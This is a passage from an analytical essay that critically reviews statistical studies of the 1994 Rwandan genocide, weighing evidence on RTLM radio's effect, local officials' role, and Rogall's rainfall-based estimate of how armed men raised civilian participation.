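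The estimate also assumes that nothing else would have changed without RTLM. Hardliners might have used Radio Rwanda more, which would have made RTLM's absence matter less. On the other hand, a comparison between neighbouring villages misses any effect RTLM had on all of them equally, such as by encouraging national leaders or starting a rumour that spread throughout a commune. For similar reasons, as Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out, the comparison cannot disprove Straus's argument that broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

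Yanagizawa-Drott adds that RTLM may have caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths. This figure assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. The assumption is doubtful because militiamen and soldiers each killed many more people than ordinary participants did. Since he found that RTLM had a larger effect on militia violence than on violence by ordinary participants, the figure could be too low even if his estimates of participation are right.

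### RTLM's range

Accounts of RTLM's reach seem to conflict. Danning says the station broadcast to the entire country, whereas Ross (2014), in *Hate Radio*, summarizes Straus as saying its range was limited to Kigali and western Rwanda. The 2009 draft estimates that people could receive the signal in about 19 per cent of the country. These accounts are easier to reconcile if RTLM was intended as a national station but had a strong signal only near its transmitters and on high or exposed ground elsewhere.

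According to Ross, Straus argues that killings took place throughout government-held territory, including places where RTLM had no audience. This is a good argument against treating the broadcasts as necessary for the genocide. It is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that nine tenths of participation had other causes.

Yanagizawa-Drott's map of reception depends on the broadcasting agency's figures for the power of the two transmitters. The agency did not supply the exact position of the main antenna, so he inferred it from the altitude. An error in power or position would change the predicted signal over large areas. He also used the software's default threshold for an adequate signal, but a determined listener in an area below that threshold could probably still have picked up the station by climbing to a higher spot.

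### Whether reception measures listening

Danning repeats a story from Li about a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told people what RTLM had reported. If reception in the area was as poor as his use of the roof suggests, Yanagizawa-Drott's map would have left out both the man and his audience.

Danning wrote his critique while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech organization. He argues that reception is a poor proxy for listening because people moved around and shared their radios. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe men taking radios to the fields, and Rwandans often farmed on slopes, where the signal was better than in the valleys. In the commune of Runyinya, the signal covered about 5 per cent of the village of Vumbi and 13 per cent of the village of Kibingo. If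 people in both villages spent their days on high ground, they might have heard RTLM about equally often.

Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on listening, so he could not check whether better RTLM reception meant that more people listened. Other studies that used similar methods did check. One of pre-war Germany compared signal strength with radio subscriptions, and one of Croatia asked people whether they listened to Serbian radio. Danning is right that the Rwandan result is less certain without such a check.

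But the errors he describes would usually make RTLM's effect look too small. If people in villages with a poor signal heard the broadcasts anyway, they would have behaved more like people in villages with a good one, shrinking the difference in prosecutions. Random mistakes in the reception map would do the same. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, tests of the software's method against real signals suggest such mistakes reduced his estimate to about 80 per cent of its true value. A coefficient of 0.5 would then correspond to a true effect of about 0.62, before allowing for people who listened elsewhere.

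Errors in measuring reception could create a false effect only if they were related to violence. Danning suggests that a government resettlement programme could have biased the measure. By the early 1990s, about three quarters of rural households had moved to hillsides or valley bottoms under the programme, and their choice may have depended on the local terrain, which also affects the predicted signal. But he gives no reason to think that this bias would make violence appear higher where reception was better.

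He also overstates the problem of movement by describing the units as cells. A cell covered perhaps 2.5 square kilometres, and a farmer could easily leave it during the day. A sector was about four times as large, so much of this movement would have stayed within the same sector.

Danning also finds it suspicious that 34 per cent of households owned a radio but only 19.8 per cent of the population had RTLM reception. The ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM began broadcasting. These households had bought their radios to listen to other stations, mainly Radio Rwanda, which could be received almost everywhere. The gap therefore doesn't show whether the map underestimates RTLM's reach.

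The census figure is consistent with the United Nations figure of less than 10 per cent, since 34 radios among 100 households of about five people each is roughly seven radios per 100 people. If radio ownership was unrelated to reception, only about 7 per cent of households had both a radio and an RTLM signal at home. For the station to have caused a tenth of participation, many people must have heard it on someone else's radio or learned of its message from others, as Danning and Mironko both think they did.

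### Whether better prediction is the right test

Danning also tested whether a village's RTLM reception helps predict how many people the courts prosecuted there. He divided the villages at random into four groups, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three of them and used it to predict prosecutions in the fourth. He did this with each group in turn for 100 random divisions, both with and without RTLM reception in the model.

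His score is the chance that the model correctly predicts which of any two villages had more prosecutions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For all violence, the model scored 0.644 with reception and 0.645 without it. For militia violence, both versions scored 0.637. For individual violence, the model scored 0.641 with reception and 0.635 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

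The effect of RTLM reception on violence can be real but too small to improve predictions, because many other things also affect violence. Danning is therefore wrong to conclude, in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, that reception is unlikely to cause violence if it does not help to predict it. The courts prosecuted 388 people in the average village, with a standard deviation of 329. A typical difference in reception between villages in the same commune would change the expected number by about 6 per cent, or 24 people. That would seldom change which of two villages had more prosecutions. Adding RTLM reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's regressions left the share of the variation explained at 65 per cent.

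The test shows that reception is of little use for explaining why some villages had many more perpetrators than others. It is also a reasonable precaution against results that depend on chance patterns in one set of data, since Yanagizawa-Drott's main result was only just significant at the 5 per cent level. But the full model ranked pairs of villages correctly only 64 per cent of the time, so it was not a very sensitive test of any single influence. Danning says that his finding does not prove the broadcasts had no effect, and he accepts that some of them helped people who were already killing to find their victims.

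### What the prosecutions count

Prosecutions would give a misleading estimate if the number of accusations in a village depended on RTLM reception for some reason other than participation. Yanagizawa-Drott points out that fewer Tutsi would have survived to testify where the broadcasts had led to more deaths, which would make his estimate too low. RTLM could not have encouraged people to bring cases, because it had stopped broadcasting before the trials began.

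A problem in the opposite direction affects the spillover estimate. Danning notes that gacaca courts prosecuted people where they committed the crime, not where they lived. If 50 militiamen from a village with good reception attacked people there and in three neighbouring villages, the records could contain up to 200 prosecutions, 150 of them outside the men's own village, even if they recruited nobody. Violence in the neighbouring villages would have increased without more people taking part. Some of the roughly 16,000 additional militia perpetrators whom Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to spillovers may therefore be the same men counted more than once.

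His label "militia violence" is also too narrow, since the first gacaca category included office-holders. An official who heard RTLM and then ordered residents to attack Tutsi would fall into that category even if he had no ties to the Interahamwe. The 29 per cent estimate could therefore partly reflect RTLM's influence on local authorities.

Overcounting also makes the national total too high. If Yanagizawa-Drott's share of 9.9 per cent is right and also applies to the roughly 230,000 people found guilty of violent offences, RTLM was responsible for about 23,000 people taking part in the violence, not 51,000.

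### Studies that find no link with participation

The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm (2017), in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, examined why the number killed varied across 142 communes, from about 100 to 55,000. According to Danning, she used Yanagizawa-Drott's reception data and found no significant association between RTLM's coverage and the level of killing, although her previous work had linked coverage to killing starting sooner. Nor did coverage matter more where more people owned radios.

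Her finding is weaker evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott than it may seem, because she studied deaths, while he studied prosecutions. She also compared communes, so she could not use the accidental differences in reception between neighbouring villages that he relied on. Communes with good reception were often in the north, where there were fewer Tutsi, and this could have hidden an effect of the broadcasts. She found more killing in communes near the centre of the country, in those where the state faced strong opposition, and in those where fewer people were married or formally employed.

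Her result is harder to reconcile with the spillovers. If reception in one village greatly increased militia violence up to 10 kilometres away, much of that effect should still appear in commune-level data. Other differences between communes could have hidden it, but an effect that large should be easier to find than the small direct one.

Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) present a stronger challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. Nyseth Nzitatira previously published as Nyseth Brehm. The three researchers used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of both coverage and participation. They found no significant association between the two, and the result held when they changed the details of the model. Their result cannot be explained by a focus on deaths, because they studied participation directly.

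A non-significant result does not rule out an effect of RTLM, because Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate implies only small differences between most neighbouring villages, which a study could easily miss. But if better measures had removed random errors from his data, an effect should have become easier to detect. It did not, which makes his figure of 10 per cent less credible, particularly as his original result was imprecise. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues did find that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, so RTLM may have influenced when the killing started more than how many people eventually joined it.

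## When and where the killing began

If RTLM set off the killing, the killing should have started first where people could hear the station. If it depended on local officials, it should have started early where they were willing and late where they refused. Straus collected dates that can help test both predictions. He defined onset as the point at which attacks on Tutsi became public and general, and combined six sources to estimate its date in about two thirds of the country's communes.

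Killing began within a day of the president's death in some places and more than two weeks later in others. Nyseth Brehm, Uggen and McElrath (2018) write in *A Dynamic Life-course Approach to Genocide* that each community had its own "clock". Li (2004), in *Echoes of violence*, thinks RTLM's broadcasts in many ways regulated the rhythm of the genocide, so one would expect these dates to be related in some way to the broadcasts.

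### Four guesses at RTLM's range

Straus did not know exactly how far RTLM's signal reached, so he compared four possible ranges with a map of when the killing began in each area.

| Assumed range | Where killing should have started first | Where it did start |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Everywhere at about the same time | Start dates differed by more than two weeks |
| Kigali and its surroundings | Kigali and nearby parts of Kigali Rural, Byumba and Gitarama | These areas had early, middle and late starts |
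| Kigali and the area around Mount Muhe | Those two areas | Mostly early starts there, but many early starts elsewhere too |
| Kigali and lower, flatter country | The low-lying prefectures | Low prefectures had every kind of start; the highest had early or middle ones |

Straus concludes that none of the four comparisons clearly supports the idea that RTLM set off the violence. This seems right for the second range, but the other comparisons weaken the case for radio less than he suggests. If everyone could hear RTLM, its broadcasts could not explain why the killing began at different times in different communes, but they could still have pushed all the communes towards violence, with local resistance determining how long each one held out.

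RTLM's main transmitter was on a mountain in the north-west, so parts of the highest prefectures probably had some of the best reception in the country, although the fourth range is based on the assumption that hills and mountains blocked the signal. One would expect early killing in those areas if broadcasts mattered.

The third range comes from a Rwandan technician who testified at the Media trial that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in Kigali. According to specifications that Yanagizawa-Drott later obtained, the Muhe transmitter was ten times as powerful as Kigali's. Some of the communes where killing began early, which Straus counted as out of range, may therefore have been within it.

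### RTLM coverage and early killing

Nyseth Brehm's research provides more direct evidence that radio affected when killing began. According to Danning, she found in 2014 that killing tended to begin earlier in communes with more RTLM coverage. The 2024 study by Nyseth Nzitatira and her colleagues used new coverage data and also linked RTLM coverage to an immediate start. The findings are not fully independent, since the same researcher worked on both, but together they make it less likely that a flaw in one signal map produced the result.

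It is harder to tell whether the broadcasts caused the early start. Both of RTLM's transmitters stood where hardliners were already powerful, so officials and soldiers there might have begun killing just as early without the station. A statistical model can account for this only if it includes good measures of hardliners' strength in each commune.

An early start also did not necessarily lead to more deaths. Nyseth Brehm found no significant association between RTLM coverage and the number killed, which suggests that communes where killing began late often caught up. In Shyanda, for example, attackers killed most of the Tutsi in a single day late in April.

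### What RTLM broadcast in April

Straus also checked whether RTLM's most inflammatory broadcasts came when most people died. He divided the genocide into a period of intense killing, from 6 April to 7 May, and a period of less killing, from 8 May to early July. He then searched 34 transcripts (973 pages) that the ICTR had produced for five signs of incitement: calls to be vigilant, calls to fight or kill, calls for listeners to defend themselves or the nation, the word "exterminate", and the word *inyenzi*.

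The broadcasts from the first period contained some incitement, but it was more frequent and more extreme in the second. Kimani, who coded a larger set of recordings, also thought RTLM became more extreme as the government lost ground to the RPF. Similarly, the judges in the Media case cited only a few broadcasts, mostly about Kigali, from the weeks of intense killing, but many from 13 May onwards. Straus argues that broadcasts from mid-May are weak evidence that radio drove the violence, because most of the Tutsi victims were already dead.

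The argument is sound, but he had very little material from April. Nine of his transcripts came from before the genocide, four from the period of intense killing and ten from the later period. The other eleven had no date. If the four transcripts were of average length, about an hour each, they would cover about four hours of broadcasting over 32 days. The undated transcripts alone could change the comparison. His list of words also omits the euphemism "work", so he could have missed incitement that listeners understood.

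Straus accepts that RTLM may have aired worse broadcasts in April and that the recordings may be missing, which is one reason he also relies on his interviews with prisoners. At least some other recordings from these weeks survive. *African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi* uses 21 RTLM transcripts from the first month and finds that the station described the violence in much the same way as newspapers in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. During the worst of the killing, those newspapers mainly described a civil war and an ethnic conflict. This supports Straus's view of the early broadcasts only weakly, because an announcer could describe the massacres as war and still tell listeners to kill.

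Counting the inflammatory language in all the surviving April transcripts would be more useful, but researchers would first have to deal with the mismatched databases that Richards and colleagues criticize. The count would still exclude whatever was on the missing tapes.

The Media judgment lists about ten attacks on people and places that RTLM had named. Straus also argues that even 200 would be a tiny share of the attacks in a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people. He is probably right, but such attacks could still have affected when the killing began. A few in Kigali in the first days could have encouraged others elsewhere.

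### The party of the bourgmestre

McDoom (2012), in *Predicting Violence within Genocides*, used Straus's dates to test whether the start of killing depended on officials. In 1993, opposition parties won control of some communes in local elections, so not all bourgmestres owed their posts to Habyarimana's party. McDoom's data cover 121 communes, and he knew which side the bourgmestre was on in 114 of them.

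| Killing began | Ruling-party bourgmestre | Opposition bourgmestre |
|---|---|---|
| 6–11 April | 53 | 11 |
| 12–17 April | 9 | 2 |
| 18–23 April | 8 | 16 |
| 24 April or later | 4 | 2 |
| No killing | 9 | 0 |

Among communes where killing took place, it had begun by 11 April in 72 per cent of those with a ruling-party bourgmestre and 35 per cent of those with an opposition one. In about half of the opposition communes, it began between 18 and 23 April, just after the interim government moved against officials in the centre and south. (McDoom's text gives different numbers for 21–23 April, but the ones used here add up to his totals.)

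McDoom then used duration analysis, which estimates how likely killing was to begin in each three-day period in a commune where it had not yet begun. He adjusted for population, literacy, wealth, distance from the front and several other factors. The odds that killing would begin were 54 per cent lower in communes with an opposition bourgmestre. They rose by 71 per cent with each neighbouring commune where killing was already under way. Distance from the front made no clear difference, which is further reason to doubt that fear of the war determined where people attacked first.

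These results support the view that local officials mattered, but McDoom did not include RTLM in his model. Opposition bourgmestres were common in Gitarama and Butare, far from the transmitter on Mount Muhe, so the apparent effect of a bourgmestre's party could partly be due to what people were able to hear. The effect of neighbouring communes has the same problem, since they often received the same broadcasts. A better test would include the bourgmestre's party, RTLM's signal and the presence of soldiers.

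McDoom also concludes that killing started later where Hutu and Tutsi were better integrated, but the evidence for this is weaker. His measure is the likelihood that a Tutsi lived in the same area as a Hutu, which tends to be high wherever there are few Tutsi. A second measure, of how evenly Tutsi were spread across a commune, did not predict when the killing began.

The bourgmestre's party did not always predict when killing would begin. Gikongoro had many opposition bourgmestres, yet killing began early there. Looking at individual communes helps explain why some held out and what ended their resistance.

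### A telephone call to Mukingo

McDoom uses Mukingo, in Ruhengeri prefecture, as an example of a commune where the killing began early. Joseph Nzirorera, the national secretary of Habyarimana's party, came from Mukingo and could telephone the commune office, when few communes had a line. On the evening of 6 April he gave instructions to Juvénal Kajelijeli, a local party loyalist, who called a meeting in a canteen. The leaders who came, including the bourgmestre of neighbouring Nkuli, agreed to kill the area's Tutsi. The next morning Kajelijeli fetched weapons from a nearby army camp and gave them to the Interahamwe. Within two days they had killed most of the Tutsi in both communes.

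If Mukingo's residents could receive RTLM, the commune would strengthen the statistical link between coverage and early killing, even though the instructions there came by telephone. The political scientist Alan Kuperman, whom Straus cites, doubts that broadcasts were essential to the genocide, partly because army officers had their own means of communication. Radio could still have helped to recruit civilians in Mukingo, where Kajelijeli later expanded his militia to 600 men.

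McDoom treats Kajelijeli as a bourgmestre loyal to the ruling party, but by McDoom's own account, Kajelijeli did not hold the post that evening. He had lost it in 1993, after the RPF demanded his removal during the peace talks, and regained it only in June 1994. His successor died in suspicious circumstances at the start of the genocide. Kajelijeli's connections to powerful people mattered more than the office. He could organize the killing because he had a powerful patron, about 80 militiamen he had trained himself, and access to the army's weapons.

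### Taba and Akayesu

The killing in Taba, in Gitarama prefecture, began on 19 April. The bourgmestre, Jean-Paul Akayesu, belonged to the MDR, the main opposition party in the area. After the president's death, he let Tutsi refugees stay at the commune office, assigned three of his ten policemen to protect them and organized patrols to keep attackers out. Hutu and Tutsi residents at first worked together, as he had urged. Soldiers and militiamen twice arrived in vehicles to attack the refugees, and the policemen drove them off.

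Geography also helped keep the killing out of Taba at first. The Nyabarongo river separated it from Kigali Rural, where killing had started early, and its three other neighbours opposed the violence too. But on 12 April the interim government moved from Kigali to Gitarama, and about a thousand Interahamwe came with it. Refugees kept arriving, and so did attackers, some with help from people inside Taba.

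On 18 April the prime minister, Jean Kambanda, summoned Gitarama's bourgmestres to a meeting. He read a statement calling for national unity, then invited extremist party leaders to speak, and they threatened the bourgmestres. At what was apparently the same meeting, the bourgmestres asked the government to stop RTLM's incitement. The next day Akayesu told several hundred residents to hunt down "accomplices" of the RPF, which they understood to mean Tutsi. Mass killing followed over the next two days. The militia moved into the commune office, and Akayesu welcomed their honorary vice-president, Silas Kubwimana, who had been his main political rival in Taba.

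The timing is good evidence that Akayesu's change of sides mattered. Residents had resisted outsiders while he told them to, and many joined the attacks after he urged them to take part. His commune was close to Kigali, and if people there could hear RTLM, almost two weeks of broadcasts had not been enough to start general killing.

But the militia had reached Gitarama in large numbers less than a week before Akayesu changed sides. A few policemen could drive off men in one or two vehicles, but they probably could not have stopped several hundred. The Interahamwe might well have killed many of Taba's Tutsi even if Akayesu had continued to refuse, though without him they would have found it harder to make hunting Tutsi look like a public duty. McDoom's account draws mainly on Akayesu's trial, where the prosecution had reason to stress his power over residents and the defence the pressure on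 him, so it is difficult to say how much choice he had.

### Butare after its prefect

Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare, was a Tutsi and opposed the genocide. Most of his bourgmestres followed him at first, though Ntaganzwa in Nyakizu did not. On 17 April the interim government removed Habyalimana and announced it on the radio. Two days later the interim president, Théodore Sindikubwabo, gave his speech about "work" at the ceremony for the new prefect. Killing spread through much of Butare within days.

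In Maraba, a commune next to Gikongoro, the change came even faster. According to McDoom, thousands of Tutsi had fled from Gikongoro to the parish of Simbi, pursued by attackers. The bourgmestre and the councillor of one sector appealed for calm and told residents not to join in. But on 17 April Sindikubwabo visited Maraba, and news of the prefect's removal arrived the same day. The bourgmestre then took part in a massacre of the 3,000 to 5,000 Tutsi at the parish. In the sector of Tare, killing began the day after the visit. In the cell that McDoom studied, a local party extremist, former soldiers and others organized the first attack groups on 19 April. Of the cell's 84 Tutsi residents, 26 survived.

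Danning infers from the sequence in Maraba that RTLM had little effect there and that organizers on the spot drove participation. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. If Maraba had poor reception, we could learn nothing from its calm before 17 April about how people responded to RTLM. If reception was good, the broadcasts had clearly not been enough to start the killing, but they could still have made people more willing to follow the organizers later. The bourgmestre also learned from the radio that Habyalimana had lost his post, and thus that resistance no longer had support from above. The effect of that broadcast is hard to separate from the effect of the government's decision.

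In Shyanda, the effects of national and local messages are easier to separate. Radio Rwanda, which reached almost all of the country, carried Sindikubwabo's speech on 19 April, but the killing in the cell McDoom studied did not begin until five days later. In between, the bourgmestre attended a meeting with the new prefect in Butare town. No one seems to know what they discussed. After he returned, two of his assistants led looting raids in neighbouring sectors, then drove to Shyanda in a commune vehicle and asked where the Tutsi were. A local butcher, long known for his hatred of Tutsi, organized the search parties. The speech may have prepared people for the killing, but the visit by commune officials fits the timing much better.

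The RPF's advance does not easily explain the timing in Butare, since its troops did not reach Maraba until 2 July. Men from Gikongoro are a stronger rival explanation, because they were already pursuing refugees into Maraba and might have started attacks there within days even without the president's visit. In research summarized by the American Economic Association, Thorsten Rogall studied another possible source of attackers, some 50,000 soldiers and militiamen whom the national leaders sent around the country. Dismissing the prefect removed an obstacle for them and also sent a message to the bourgmestres.

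McDoom thinks outside help could have prolonged the resistance. He suggests that the UN could have sent peacekeepers to Butare and Gitarama before 20 April, while local officials and residents would still have supported them. The two prefectures were home to nearly a third of Rwanda's Tutsi. This is plausible for places like Taba, where a few policemen had already repelled small attacks, but it is much less certain that it would have worked against the army.

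### Who could replace an official

The lowest officials were the easiest to replace. A man from Shyanda, who became cell head after the genocide, told McDoom that his predecessor had asked a group why they were going to kill and loot at someone's home. They replied that his leniency would sabotage their programme, and their leader told him he was no longer in charge of the cell. In Maraba too, men without government posts took over from cell and sector officials who had not supported the killing.

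McDoom thinks bourgmestres were more important. Residents did not know how much pressure their bourgmestres were under and still saw them as the legitimate authorities, so the bourgmestres' support gave the butcher in Shyanda and the party leader in Maraba authority they had lacked. Both men had been extremists for years, but many people joined them only after their communes' officials changed sides. This is fairly good evidence that official approval helped turn small groups into crowds.

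In Kivu and Kinyamakara, soldiers or police gave the approval instead of the bourgmestre, and in Mukingo a former bourgmestre did. These cases suggest that mass participation needed someone who could claim to act for those in power and had armed men to support him, whatever his office.

Even willing officials usually needed armed support. Kajelijeli depended on weapons from the army, and Ntaganzwa on firepower from the National Police. The attackers at Maraba's parish had the bourgmestre with them, but the attack also followed the president's visit and the prefect's removal. None of these cases shows that a bourgmestre's order could have produced a massacre on that scale if the army and the central government had opposed it.

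The bourgmestre of Giti is the best example of an official who may have prevented the killing altogether. Straus describes Giti as the one commune under government control where no genocidal violence occurred. McDoom argues in *Predicting violence within genocide* (2014) that where extremists had weak control, their struggle with moderates could delay or avert violence. Giti seems to fit this argument, but in his 2012 data McDoom counts all nine communes without killing as rebel-held or demilitarized at the time of the president's death. His data therefore include no commune that avoided killing under government control.

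McDoom and Straus may have classified Giti differently only because the RPF captured it so soon. This also makes Giti hard to compare with Taba, where Akayesu kept the killers out for almost two weeks. If the RPF had taken Taba on 17 April, researchers might now cite Akayesu as another bourgmestre who prevented a massacre.

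## Whether organisers on the ground raised civilian participation

Most of the prisoners Straus interviewed described someone recruiting them in person, and in communes such as Taba and Maraba mass killing began soon after officials changed sides and armed men arrived. Neither kind of evidence shows how many residents would have killed anyway. Organizers also chose where to send militiamen, so a simple comparison of places with and without them would understate their effect if they were sent where residents were holding back, and overstate it if they were sent where residents were already willing.

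Economists have tried to get around this problem by finding accidents of weather or history that gave some places more organisers, or more obedient residents, than others. The method works only if those accidents did not affect the killing in any other way; otherwise, the estimate includes those other effects too.

### Rain on the dirt tracks

National leaders sent soldiers and militiamen around the country, mostly by vehicle. In 1994 only the few main roads were in reasonable condition, and the average village was about seven kilometres from one. Rogall (2015), in *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, reasoned that a wet track, especially a long one, would have made it harder for these men to reach a village during the genocide.

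He estimated the rain that fell along the straight line between each of 1,433 villages (sectors, as in the radio study) and the nearest main road. Remote villages differ from others in wealth, schooling and much else, so he adjusted for distance to the road, the usual rainfall along the same line in earlier years, and rainfall in the village. The remaining variation reflected whether the route to a distant village happened to be unusually wet in 1994.

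Like Yanagizawa-Drott, Rogall used gacaca prosecutions to measure violence. He ran two regressions, which in simplified form are:

log(M) = −0.509 × (log D × log R) + other terms

log(K) = −0.661 × (log D × log R) + other terms

- M is the number of people prosecuted in the first gacaca category, which he treats as armed men.
- K is the number prosecuted in the second category, which he treats as civilians.
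- D is the distance to the main road.
- R is the rain along the way during the genocide.

Rain on a long track reduced both numbers. If it affected civilians only by keeping armed men away, dividing one coefficient by the other gives the effect of the armed men:

−0.661 ÷ −0.509 ≈ 1.30

A 1 per cent increase in armed men led to about 1.3 per cent more civilian perpetrators. The courts prosecuted about 430,000 people in the second category, used here for civilians, and 77,000 in the first, used for armed men, or 5.6 civilians for each armed man. Multiplying 5.6 by 1.3 gives Rogall's main result, that each additional armed man led to 7.3 more civilian perpetrators (95 per cent confidence interval about 4.4 to 10.1). Rogall (2021), in *Data and Code*, gives the same figure for the published version.

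At the average distance from a road, one standard deviation more rain meant about 16 fewer armed men per village, compared with an average of 52. If each armed man accounted for 7.3 civilian perpetrators, that is about 117 fewer civilian perpetrators per village, compared with an average of 290.

Comparing villages directly, without using rainfall, gives an effect only half as large. Rogall attributes the gap to organizers sending men to places where few residents were taking part. He also thinks men from outside may have been more ruthless than local policemen. Some evidence indicates that organizers chose their targets. Villages in communes with a larger Tutsi minority had more first-category prosecutions, and wet tracks made less difference there, which suggests organizers took more trouble to reach them. But the gap could also mean that rain reduced civilian participation in some other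 way, in which case the estimate of 7.3 is too high.

### The claim about 50,000 men

Rogall combines this result with an estimate that the national leaders had about 50,000 soldiers and militiamen to send out. He concludes that without these men there would have been about 83 per cent fewer perpetrators. If deaths were proportional to the number of perpetrators, the men were also directly or indirectly responsible for the same share of the deaths. The American Economic Association repeats the claim that they accounted for more than 80 per cent.

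This result is much less secure than the estimate of 7.3. The militias grew to 20,000 to 30,000 men only after most of the Tutsi victims were dead, and much of the army was needed to fight the RPF. If only 20,000 men had travelled, the same calculation would attribute about a third of perpetrators to them. One man could have visited several villages, though, and drawn in civilians at each. The calculation also assumes that the effect would stay the same if every outside fighter disappeared, although rain typically changed the number of outside fighters in a village by only about 16.

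Rogall argues that stopping the armed groups in Kigali alone would have halved the number of deaths. To reach this estimate, he has to assume that the main cities held armed men in proportion to their populations. His results support Dallaire's view that early intervention could have saved many lives, but they do not support a figure as definite as half.

### What else the rain could have stopped

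Wet tracks would have slowed civilians too, but this probably matters little because fewer than 1 per cent of people owned a car or truck, and most civilians who took part killed close to home. The interim government also declared a curfew immediately after the president's death, so few civilians could travel in the first five days. When Rogall used only the rain from those days, he got almost the same estimate, 1.33, though with a margin of error more than twice as large. He also found a similar effect in communes that no main road passed through.

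Officials are a bigger problem because prefects, party leaders and commune employees also travelled by vehicle, and the curfew would not have stopped them, since officials enforced it. A track too wet for a truckload of Interahamwe might also have been too wet for the assistant bourgmestres who drove to Shyanda shortly before the killing began there. The result for communes without a main road reduces this problem a little, because a bourgmestre there would not usually have set out from a main road, but a visiting prefect or minister probably would have.

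The court records also don't separate militiamen from officials, because the first gacaca category includes office-holders as well as armed men. Strictly, 7.3 is the effect of one more leader, organizer or fighter whose presence depended on the state of the track. This is good evidence that people on the ground raised participation, but it can't be used to work out how much of the increase came from militiamen and how much from the officials who worked with them.

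The coarse rainfall data are another difficulty. They give one estimate for each square of about 11 by 11 kilometres, so a village and most of the track leading to it often lay in the same square. Since Rogall also adjusted for rain in the village, he had only small differences in rainfall left to work with.

He checked the result by substituting rain from each year between 1983 and 2014. Rain in other years could not have delayed anyone in 1994, so 1994 should stand out. The 1994 result does stand out, but less clearly than his margins of error imply. Of the 32 years, one had a stronger negative link with civilian violence than 1994 did, and two had a stronger link with armed-group violence. By chance alone, a given year would rank that high about 6 per cent and 9 per cent of the time, respectively.

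Mass graves are evidence that does not depend on prosecutions. A village at the average distance from a road was 37 per cent less likely to have a mass grave if the rain between the village and the road was one standard deviation heavier. Only about 5 per cent of villages had a mass grave, and soldiers could have filled some of them without much civilian help. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that rain affected only who was prosecuted.

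### Example, orders and force

Rogall also asked whether armed men forced residents to kill or led them by giving orders and showing them how. He had no direct nationwide evidence, so he worked out what each possibility would imply.

| Test | If residents followed | If residents fought back | What Rogall found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of armed men where there were more Tutsi | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
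| Effect of each further armed man | Smaller than the last | Larger than the last | Smaller in most villages, larger where mixed marriages were most common |

The reasoning behind the second test is that a few armed men could achieve little against a village that resisted, so each extra man would add more than the last until the group was strong enough to win. If the village did not resist, the first few men could organize most of the residents, and later arrivals would add less.

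The exceptions were about 9 per cent of villages, where many Hutu and Tutsi had married each other. They included villages in Huye commune, where Hutu and Tutsi are known to have fought off attackers together. The finding is plausible because people there would have had to attack their own relatives, but Rogall warns that the number of villages is small.

Rogall concludes that in most places armed men acted as role models and civilians followed their orders, or, in the words of the published version, that the armed men "invoked civilians' obedience". The tests do not really support such a specific conclusion, because they only distinguish following from open resistance. A man who never fought the militia but joined an attack out of fear of it would look the same in these data as one who joined willingly. Rogall acknowledges that he cannot identify people who opposed the killing but were too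 frightened to resist.

Hatzfeld's interviews with killers contain evidence that militiamen both instructed and intimidated civilians. In one passage, the Interahamwe guided people who did not know how to kill. In another, a killer recalled that it "could be serious" when militiamen noticed people idling, and that the militiamen would shout that they had come a long way to help. Many of Straus's prisoners also named intimidation by other Hutu as a reason for taking part. Rogall's results are therefore better evidence against widespread armed resistance than against fear as a motive.

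The second test also fits awkwardly with his main result. If 1 per cent more armed men led to 1.3 per cent more civilian perpetrators, civilian participation rose faster than the number of armed men, which is not what one would expect if each additional man added less. The two results could both hold if men from outside were more effective than the local ones already there, or if the true figure is below 1, which the margin of error allows. Still, the mismatch is another reason to treat the evidence on how armed men recruited people as tentative.

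Rogall then asked whether radio could have replaced the armed men. If they mainly brought news and instructions, they should have made less difference where more Hutu owned radios. He found no sign of this and inferred that the organisers could not have made up for a lack of armed men with more propaganda. However, the estimate is so imprecise that armed men could have mattered either much less or much more where radios were common. He also measured radio ownership rather than listening, and only for whole communes. Some of what armed men did probably required them to be there, but this test provides little evidence for that.

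### Rainy Saturdays before the genocide

Rogall and three colleagues used rain in a different way to study *umuganda*, the compulsory communal labour that the government had reintroduced in 1974 and held on Saturdays. Officials held meetings before or after the work, where they promoted the ruling party. By the early 1990s these meetings were openly political.

There are no figures for how many Saturday work meetings took place or who attended. Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2015), in *Preparing for Genocide*, therefore used heavy rain instead. They assumed that it led officials to cancel the meetings or that fewer people enjoyed them. For each village, they counted the Saturdays with more than 10 millimetres of rain between October 1990 and March 1994, and compared villages in the same commune. The average village had about 18.

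In slides on the same research, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2016) report that each additional rainy Saturday lowered the share of Hutu prosecuted as civilian perpetrators by 0.32 percentage points. The average share was 7.7 per cent, so this is a reduction of about 4.2 per cent. Rain on the other six days of the week made no significant difference.

The main result changed little between versions of the study, and their figures differ mostly because they use different units. An early summary of *Preparing for Genocide* puts the reduction at 5 per cent for each rainy Saturday. The revised working paper puts it at 16 per cent for one standard deviation, and the published version at 17 per cent. One standard deviation was 4.24 Saturdays, so a reduction of 4.2 per cent per Saturday is equivalent to about 18 per cent per standard deviation.

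The comparison with other weekdays is a good test of whether rain affected participation by changing harvests or incomes, since rain on Tuesdays should then have mattered too. But rain on Saturdays could also have disrupted markets, party rallies or anything else that people did mainly on that day. Rogall could show that wet tracks were associated with fewer armed men, but he and his colleagues had no attendance figures, so they could not check that wet Saturdays meant fewer meetings.

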